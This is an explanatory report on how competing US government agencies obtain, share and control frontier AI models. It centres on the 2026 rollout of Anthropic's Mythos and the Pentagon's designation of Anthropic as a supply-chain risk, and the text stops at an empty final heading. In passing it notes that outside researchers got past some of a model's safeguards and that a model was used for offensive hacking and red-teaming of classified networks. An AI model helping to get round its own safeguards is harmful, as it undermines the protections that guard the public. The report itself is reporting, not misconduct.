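# How Competing Government Agencies Share and Direct Powerful AI Systems

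## What agencies compete for when they compete for an AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can sort intercepted messages, plan a supply convoy, search a program for security flaws and draft a regulation, so when the US government obtains one, many agencies have a use for it. They compete over access, meaning permission and the technical means to use the model. Agencies that share a system also compete over tasking, meaning the decision about which job the system does next and for whom. Private companies build these models, so they are also parties to the dispute. Nearly all of the public record on the subject is American, and other governments divide the work differently.

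### The agencies and their uses for a model

| Body | Its job | What it wants from a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) | Runs the armed forces | Help with planning, logistics, weapons and cyber operations, for any lawful purpose |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts signals, breaks codes, protects classified networks | Faster sorting of intercepts; software flaws, both to exploit and to close |
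| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits spies, analyses intelligence, carries out covert action | Analysis of reports; support for secret operations |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Coordinates the intelligence agencies | Shared tools and common rules across those agencies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks | Early discovery of flaws, and wide patching |
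| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models for the Commerce Department | Early access, to measure what a model can do |
| Treasury | Safeguards the financial system | Warning of weak points in banks and payment systems |
| Department of Energy | Safeguards the electric grid; runs national laboratories | Warning of weak points in the grid; scientific research |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Oversees agency budgets and sets rules for their technology | Consistent rules for civilian use |
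| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Agencies that follow one cyber policy |
| National Security Council | Brings security disputes to the president for decision | Agreement among the agencies, or a clear choice for the president |

Officials have stated only some of these wants in public; the rest follow from each body's job. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes the clearest statement, from an administration official. The official said the Pentagon objects to a supplier's limits on military use. The Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the grid and has little reason to care about those limits. Two departments can therefore have good reasons to reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

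The military and the intelligence community also overlap. The NSA belongs both to the Pentagon and to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that the DNI coordinates, and so do the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their pictures. A dispute between the military and the intelligence community may therefore occur within a single agency.

The competing agencies also start from unequal positions. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found AI contracts at 28 of 441 federal agencies. They put the Defense Department's share at $90 billion and that of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, at $197 million. The $90 billion is evidently the contracts' maximum value, since all agencies together had committed only $7.2 billion, but the gap between the two departments is enormous on any reading. Denford and his co-authors expect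 federal AI policy to become a contest over which agencies have the staff and systems to use models.

### Five powers over a model

An official who says an agency "controls" a model may mean any of several things. Suppose a company offers the government a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs electrical substations.

Obtaining an AI system takes money, a contract, security approval for the network on which the model will run, and a company willing to sell. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other heads of intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors.

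The terms of use remain unsettled even after an agency signs a contract. The supplier may forbid certain uses, the agency may insist on being allowed any lawful use, and the agency's own lawyers may add further limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refuses to allow mass surveillance or the development of fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios, the Pentagon considers those categories too vague to plan around.

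The power to test a model means being able to measure what it can do and how it fails. A testing office may have no say over who buys the model or how they use it. It can even depend on the supplier's cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a framework for assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models, but Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) noted that the framework is voluntary. For national security uses, the president assigned the NSA and the DNI to write test methods.

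Agencies also compete over tasking, which means deciding what the system works on. For example, someone must decide whether to use the substation model tonight on American software, so that utilities can fix it, or on a foreign power's equipment. This decision arises only when agencies share a system. If each agency has its own copy, each sets its own tasks, and the government as a whole never chooses between the two jobs. Access is fragmented when agencies hold different models on different terms, with no common rule.

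Finally, agencies compete for the power to halt a single job, end one agency's use of the system, or shut the system off. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has this power by default. In NSPM-11, the president told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That instruction limits suppliers, but it doesn't settle whether, for example, the Energy Department could halt a military job that puts the grid at risk.

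### Why software that can be copied is still scarce

Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, which makes the competition look odd. Why not give every agency a copy?

Agencies compete partly for compute, the chips and running time that a model needs. Secret work has to run on classified networks, so an agency can't just rent capacity from a commercial data centre when demand jumps. The White House gave its science adviser and OMB 90 days to plan for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across the national security agencies, including new high-security facilities, which suggests that officials thought the agencies didn't have enough. Access can also be scarce because a supplier restricts a model. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, and several agencies had to ask whether they could join.

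Agencies also compete over what the model finds, because one agency's use of a finding can prevent another's. If the model finds a flaw in a widely used router that nobody else knows about, the NSA could use the flaw to read a foreign government's traffic, though each use risks alerting the target. CISA would rather tell the manufacturer, who would issue a patch, and the NSA would lose access wherever the target installed it. While the NSA keeps quiet, American hospitals and utilities with the same router stay exposed. Officials call the agencies' competing stakes in such a decision "equities". Running more copies of the model does not relieve this conflict and may well worsen it, since two agencies searching the same code can find the same flaw, neither knowing what the other plans to do with it.

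Agencies can also want incompatible things done to the same target. An intelligence officer may want a foreign server to keep running so they can keep reading it, while a military commander wants it disabled within days and a prosecutor wants the disk intact. Any one of them can ruin the job for the other two, so agencies practise deconfliction: before an operation starts, they check that it will not spoil another agency's. More chips would shorten the queue for a model, but they would only let all three agencies reach the server faster, without settling what should be done to it.

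### Military, intelligence and police powers

American law sorts these jobs by the authority behind them. Title 10 of the United States Code, the compiled federal statutes, provides much of the legal framework for the Pentagon and the armed services, and Title 50 does the same for the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Law enforcement rests largely on other titles, above all Title 18, which covers federal crimes and criminal procedure.

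One capable model could serve the military, the NSA and the FBI. Under Title 10, a military command might use it to shut down an enemy's air-defence network just before an air strike. Under Title 50, the NSA might use it to copy messages from a foreign ministry's mail server without disrupting the server. FBI agents with a judge's warrant might use it to search a ransomware gang's computer for admissible evidence. The technical steps could be nearly the same, but the operations would differ in who orders them, what approval that person needs, and which congressional committees are told.

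The rules are strictest for covert action, which the statute defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding, and the intelligence committees must receive notice of it. Congress exempted traditional military activities and traditional law enforcement from the definition. According to the drafters' 1991 explanation, a military activity counts as traditional if a US commander directs it, if it relates to fighting that is under way or for which national leaders have approved planning, and if the United States will acknowledge its role in the overall operation. In August 2018, Congress extended the exemption by classing clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities.

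Lawyers still argue about the line between the two titles, and they often cite the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Navy SEALs carried it out, but Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, described it on television as a "title 50" operation under his own command. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney 2012) opens with that claim. *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (Wall 2011) quotes another part of the same interview, in which Panetta called Vice Admiral William McRaven, the head of the special operations command, "the real commander". The same men with the same weapons could have flown the same mission under Title 10, because the legal label depended on the chain of command and not on the equipment.

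An agency that can choose which of these labels applies to its work can to some extent choose its overseers. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was classing secret intelligence gathering as preparation for possible future battles, which kept the work away from the committee's scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service also reported legal observers' warning that the two titles overlap and reinforce each other more than the shorthand suggests. When agencies share an AI system, a request to find a way into a certain server looks the same whoever types it, so somebody has to attach the legal authority to each job before it runs.

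### Why agencies guard their independence

Political scientists have studied this sort of rivalry for more than half a century under the name of bureaucratic politics. Graham Allison started much of this research with his work on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, published in 1969 and 1971. He observed that most people explain a government's actions as if one person had weighed the options and picked the best. Allison added two other explanations. One is that a government's action is often just what large organisations produce by following their own routines. The other is that the leaders of these organisations bargain, each seeing the problem from his own position, and the outcome may be something that none of them wanted.

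Allison's best example concerns a shared piece of technology. On October 4, 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, and the flight that discovered the Soviet missiles took place on October 14. He says the CIA and the Air Force spent part of those ten days arguing over whose pilots should fly. The CIA argued that this was an intelligence operation and that its U-2s were better at evading Soviet missiles. The Pentagon wanted a uniformed officer at the controls in case the plane came down. Air Force pilots got the job, but they first had to train on the CIA's aircraft. Air Force Magazine (2005) attributed the handover to President Kennedy's fear of a repeat of 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down the CIA pilot Francis Gary Powers. The two accounts may both be right. Agencies in a turf fight usually have a respectable argument for their position, so outsiders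 struggle to tell whether the argument or the rivalry is motivating them.

Morton Halperin, who had worked on defence policy in government, added the idea of organisational essence, the dominant view within an agency of its mission and the abilities it needs. *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War* (Ahne and McBrien, 2012) stresses his further points that officials in these fights mostly believe they are serving the national interest, and that their influence depends most on their relationship with the president. Secrecy also helps officials get their way. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) describes how two CIA leaders won approval for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They persuaded Kennedy that the plan was too sensitive to share with most of the experts at the State Department and the CIA itself, and they took every paper away with them after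 each briefing.

The economist Anthony Downs thought that agencies want to grow, but James Q. Wilson thought that they want autonomy most, ahead of budgets, powers and staff. By autonomy he meant undisputed jurisdiction over a field, with few rivals and few constraints from above. *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison 1995) starts from Wilson's view and describes three kinds of behaviour to look for when something threatens an agency's autonomy: agencies dodge control by elected officials, fight off other agencies, and refuse jobs that distract from their main task. The refusals are hard to explain if agencies want to grow. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, and the Department of Agriculture tried for years to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget, according to davekasten, a policy consultant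 who reviewed Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*.

Applied to AI, these ideas imply that agencies will prefer having their own model, on their own contract, to waiting in a queue for a shared one, even when sharing would cost less. They can be expected to fight hardest over work that no statute clearly assigns, which probably includes the testing of frontier models because it is so new. Agencies that handle secrets will probably cite secrecy as a reason to exclude others.

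Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's explanations and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Caughey and colleagues (2019) found that scholars still do not agree on how to define or measure bureaucratic autonomy. Because the theory is this loose, it can explain almost any quarrel after the event, so the useful cases are those in which Downs and Wilson predict different behavior. One such case is the dull work of a shared system, such as managing the queue or fixing flaws in other people's software. Downs would expect agencies to volunteer for this work because it brings money and staff, while Wilson would expect most of them to try to hand it to someone else.

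## Which agencies got Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and immediately restricted access because testers had used it to find the kind of critical software flaws that normally only the world's best hackers can find. The company gave the model to a limited group through Project Glasswing and asked members to use it to search their own software for flaws before attackers could. That spring, a US agency that wanted Mythos mostly had to get onto Anthropic's list or wait for the White House to negotiate a place.

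Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 organisations, only 12 of which the company had named at the launch. Most of what the public knows about agency access therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and it is incomplete.

| Agency | Access to Mythos, April to July 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using the Preview by April 19; some analysts lost the newer Mythos 5 in June | Anonymous sources |
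| CAISI | Testing the Preview by April 21 | Press reports |
| CISA | None on April 21; full access to the Preview from about June 10 | Anonymous sources |
| Treasury | Asking for it in April; no report confirms that it got the model | Anonymous sources |
| Energy | Interested in April; no report confirms that it got the model | An anonymous official |
| Other Cabinet departments | Told on April 14 to expect news; many still waiting in early June | An email that Bloomberg saw; anonymous sources |

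### Why the NSA had it before CISA

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior government officials on what the model could do in both attack and defence. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) lists CISA and the Commerce Department among those briefed. A company official would not say whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, which was trying to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk".

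On launch day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to Washington and urged them to try Mythos on their own systems. Within days, Bessent's own department was asking for access, according to *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In an April 14 email seen by Bloomberg, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, told officials at the Cabinet departments that OMB was setting up protections that would let them begin using Mythos. He didn't promise access or say when it might come, but said they would get more information "in the coming weeks".

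Barbaccia said in the email that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Civilian departments could therefore expect to get the model later, perhaps in a more limited form, and under safeguards that the intelligence agencies were helping to write.

On April 19, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. One source said the NSA was among the Glasswing members that Anthropic had not named, and one said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported, also from two sources, that CISA did not have access.

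CISA got full access to the Preview around June 10, according to people who spoke to DiMolfetta (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). CISA, which helps other organizations patch their software, got access at least seven weeks later than the agency that breaks into foreign networks.

No published report shows that anyone ranked spying above defence. CISA had attended Anthropic's briefings, so it knew about Mythos, but its weakness as an agency may have held it back. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the president still associated CISA with a former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The administration had also shifted influence over cyber policy to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who was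 negotiating access for civilian agencies as a group. An agency that waits for a group deal will usually get access later than one with its own arrangement. Axios could not tell whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed its request.

The other civilian agencies waited too, and many of their technology chiefs blamed Cairncross's office. Five people described the complaints to Defense One in early June (*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026). One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said the office had gone nearly silent while private companies used the model freely. Another said that nobody had briefed them. Anthropic had held its own briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May.

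A fourth person partly disagreed, saying that the National Cyber Director's office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. This person also said the model was no "magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to check each flaw it reported and decide what to do about it. Both accounts can be true, because an office that wants a single deal for everyone has a reason to stop departments from making their own. But the White House had not told the departments what the deal was or when to expect it.

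### The argument over 120 users

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The administration objected. *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, cites several people familiar with the talks who said officials were worried about security. That worry was plausible, since Anthropic was then investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. The report attributes a second reason to only one person, who said some White House officials feared Anthropic lacked the compute to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use.

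The second reason matters most for the question of how to share a scarce system, and it was at least plausible. Anthropic had suffered outages that spring and had at times rationed its chatbot at peak hours. Some White House advisers, including David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had run AI policy for the president, speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason Anthropic had limited the release.

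But there are less drastic ways to protect the government's share of computing power than keeping 70 organisations out. The Journal noted that AI companies can give certain users, such as the government, priority when capacity runs short. The agencies could have kept their access through a reserved block of capacity, while the newcomers used the rest. The Journal's report does not indicate that officials asked for one. A reserved block would not have addressed the security concern, though, which may have been the deciding objection.

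Five weeks later, officials no longer objected. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice the number it had proposed in April. The company credited several weeks of close work with the US government and others. Neither side has publicly explained why the officials changed their minds or said whether they received any assurance about compute.

### Older chips and the NSA's contract

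The intelligence agencies were also short of facilities that could hold the newest chips, a problem unrelated to the length of Anthropic's list. For years they had budgeted too little for such facilities. They run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks for secret work, which sit in separate data centres cut off from the public internet.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report of May 23 based almost entirely on unnamed current and former officials, said the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, and the networks had too few of them. The chip requires a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling. The agencies could have used unclassified networks instead,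 but they would have risked exposing secrets. Mythos also ran better on the new chips, but it could run on the previous generation.

That technical detail seems to have influenced the NSA's choice of supplier. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation, and officials described her decision as a way around the chip shortage. The NSA could not readily have switched to OpenAI, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

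Anthropic and the government were also finalising a classified contract for the NSA. It left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic and had since obtained from other suppliers. It also included a provision to keep the model from being used on Americans' data. White House officials wanted the contract to be a template for other companies, and intelligence officials hoped it would help secure a deal with OpenAI.

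Officials said the intelligence agencies had accepted the carve-out readily because the law already bars the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and tightly limits what they may collect on Americans abroad. This explains why one part of the Pentagon could accept terms that the department had rejected. The NSA picks up some Americans' messages while listening to foreigners, and the public doesn't know whether the agency must remove those messages under the carve-out before giving intercepts to the model. No public account confirms that the two sides signed the contract.

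The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the intelligence agencies and facilities that could house Grace Blackwells. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Even with all the money, the agencies would have waited a long time for the new data centres. Until those were ready, the models that an agency could run on secret material depended partly on the chips it already had.

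In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, beyond the defensive work that Glasswing existed to support, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to guide its use. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarised the report and noted that nobody had established whether the engineers helped with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it.

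### The June order that cut off parts of the NSA

On June 9 Anthropic released two new models built on the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing members. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government export control directive to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

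The Commerce Department imposed the controls, but the White House made the decision. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and the president agreed that it was a risk, according to PBS. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a reported concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic objected that the researchers' method had exposed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws in the company's tests.

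The NSA then lost part of its access. One of the two anonymous sources for Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* said some of the agency's analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose Mythos. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the order did not affect its other models. But a US official told Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weak points, no longer had Mythos at all because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Different parts of the NSA may have had access on different terms.

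The government had aimed the order at foreigners, and the NSA employs American citizens. As far as anyone has shown, nobody decided that the NSA should lose the model. It lost access because the supplier could not apply the order's nationality rule selectively. Earlier that month, the president had told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depend on. In this case the company disabled the model on the government's own instructions, so a guarantee from the supplier would not have helped unless someone in the government had also checked which agencies the order would affect.

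The public learned of the red-team work through a misunderstanding. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. When The Economist repeated the remark, many people online took it to mean that an AI system had operated uncontrolled in secret networks. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* recounts that Joshi said on June 21 that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the quotation had lost its context. The US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

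Two days later, an official gave the Associated Press a similar account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies worked together on the test through Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though it could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The correction relies on two anonymous accounts, possibly from the same official, and the NSA declined to comment. Even the milder version shows that the government lost a useful defensive tool when the red teams lost Mythos.

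Commerce eased its controls in two steps. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". They also report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies that it did not name. The published accounts of the letter do not explain how Commerce chose the partners, and none confirms that the NSA's red teams were among them. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, but it was still coordinating with the government before readmitting the rest of Glasswing's members.

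### Who decided, and by what ranking

The power to decide who got Mythos changed hands several times. Anthropic drew up the first list. By late April White House officials could persuade the company not to expand it, although they publicly cited no law requiring the company to consult them. Wiles herself decided on the NSA's access, while Cairncross's office and OMB handled the civilian departments. In June the president and the Commerce Department took over, and for two weeks Lutnick decided who could use Mythos 5. Agencies rarely had the final say on whether they got the model, though they chose what to do with it once they had it.

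No written ranking of the agencies' needs is publicly known. A classified one could exist, but technology chiefs at large departments complained in June that they had heard nothing, which would be odd if their departments were on it. The evidence suggests instead that each gatekeeper applied its own test. Anthropic looked for organisations that maintain important software or infrastructure. The White House worried about leaks and, by one account, about the government's share of the compute. Commerce wanted partners it could trust.

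None of these tests compares one agency's need with another's. No official had to decide, for example, whether a week of Mythos would do more good on a foreign ministry's network or on the Treasury's payment systems. The order of access seems to have depended on agencies' contacts, skills and freedom to make their own arrangements. The NSA was strong in all three, so it might have come first under a careful ranking as well. CISA's long wait is harder to defend, because its job was close to what Anthropic had set up Glasswing to do.

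### From July to December

An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that over the summer CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests other agencies' defences, was scanning government software with Mythos and had already found a "large number" of flaws. The NSA had the model in August, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). It was using the model to test the military's network defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The officials did not describe how the agency divided its time between the two tasks.

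Ordinary Claude models spread much more widely. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made Fable 5.1 available on September 1 in GovCloud, its service for government and regulated customers. On October 27 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer discounted Claude products to all three branches of the federal government and to states, tribes and local authorities. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported that, by Anthropic's count, about 500 government organisations were using Claude by then. Most of them were presumably not federal. These products were a poor substitute for Mythos in cybersecurity, the job technology chiefs had wanted it for. Fable 5, at least, had passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

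More agencies gained access to Mythos itself at the start of December. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that eligible cybersecurity teams across the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through GovCloud. Teams first had to pass Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program and meet further requirements, so civilian agencies still needed the company's approval eight months after the launch, though they no longer needed a place on a secret list.

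Having enough staff may soon matter more than having access to the model. Some Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the members had fixed. The contractor Booz Allen said one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. People who know each system must still confirm the flaws and approve the repairs, and Anthropic expects that work to become the bottleneck. An agency that has lost a third of its workforce could wait months for the model and then have too few people to act on the results.

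## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and the agencies that kept using it

On February 27, 2026, less than six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The order arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Within about a week, a dozen civilian agencies had begun cutting off Claude. By the end of October, those agencies could buy Claude at a discount, while the Pentagon still treated Anthropic as a security risk.

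### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public history of what followed. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

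The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Senior officials told The New York Times that the company had given them 25 pages of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of these but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which left his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, little room to compromise.

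Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Amodei refused on February 26. The company said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The president posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline.

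### Why neither side would give way

On surveillance, Anthropic objected to the word "lawful" itself. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because Congress wrote the law before this was possible.

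He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current models would make mistakes that endangered soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

The Pentagon's first argument was that suppliers have no authority over how the military uses their products. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they can't remove a company's executives. Congress can also ban a use of AI, and on this view a supplier that writes its own ban into a contract is making a decision that belongs to Congress.

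Officials also argued that a supplier's limits could hinder troops during an operation. Michael wrote in a March 2 memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Such a call would be useless in, for example, a large missile attack, when a defence system may have to choose and hit targets faster than any person can approve them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argued that commanders can't safely build a plan around a company's product if they don't know how it will interpret its own limits, even if it never intends to interfere. He accepted that a company may criticise the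 government and refuse its business, but wrote that uncertainty about a critical system is a real military disadvantage.

The evidence that Anthropic would interfere was weaker than the argument. Michael's main example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned, in a conversation with a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive did nothing further, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

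The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over who would decide borderline cases, such as whether searching purchased phone records counts as mass surveillance, and neither wanted to leave that judgment to the other. They did not disagree about any job that the Pentagon said it had planned. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon had no intention of using Claude for either of the two purposes.

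### How far the ban reached

About an hour after the president's post, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him this power. On March 3 he signed two formal designations, which were narrower and rested on different laws.

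| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Effect on Anthropic | Excluded it from contracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Excluded its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
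| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck it down on August 27 | The court upheld it 2-1 on September 25 |

Two courts were involved because the 2018 act lets an excluded company take its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

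Neither designation bound civilian departments, which stopped using Claude because the president told them to. The General Services Administration (GSA) took Claude off its shared AI platform the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP". The Treasury announced it was ending all use of Claude, the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work involving Claude. Some of these agencies had little or no part in national security, and the judge found no evidence that such a broad ban was needed to protect national security.

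On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and the section 3252 designation. GSA then restored Anthropic to its platform and its main purchasing list, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They cited Amodei's public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of his customers, according to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

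The two decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with every other agency, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The Justice Department had told Lin's court that section 3252 did not stop contractors from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon could forbid that only under some other authority.

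The civilian agencies were slow to use their legal freedom. In late April, White House officials were still discussing how to withdraw OMB's instruction not to use Anthropic, and in June one person close to the agencies said there was still a general prohibition on dealing with the company. Even with a court order, a technology chief would have had good reason to wait for a signal from the White House.

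### What the two courts decided

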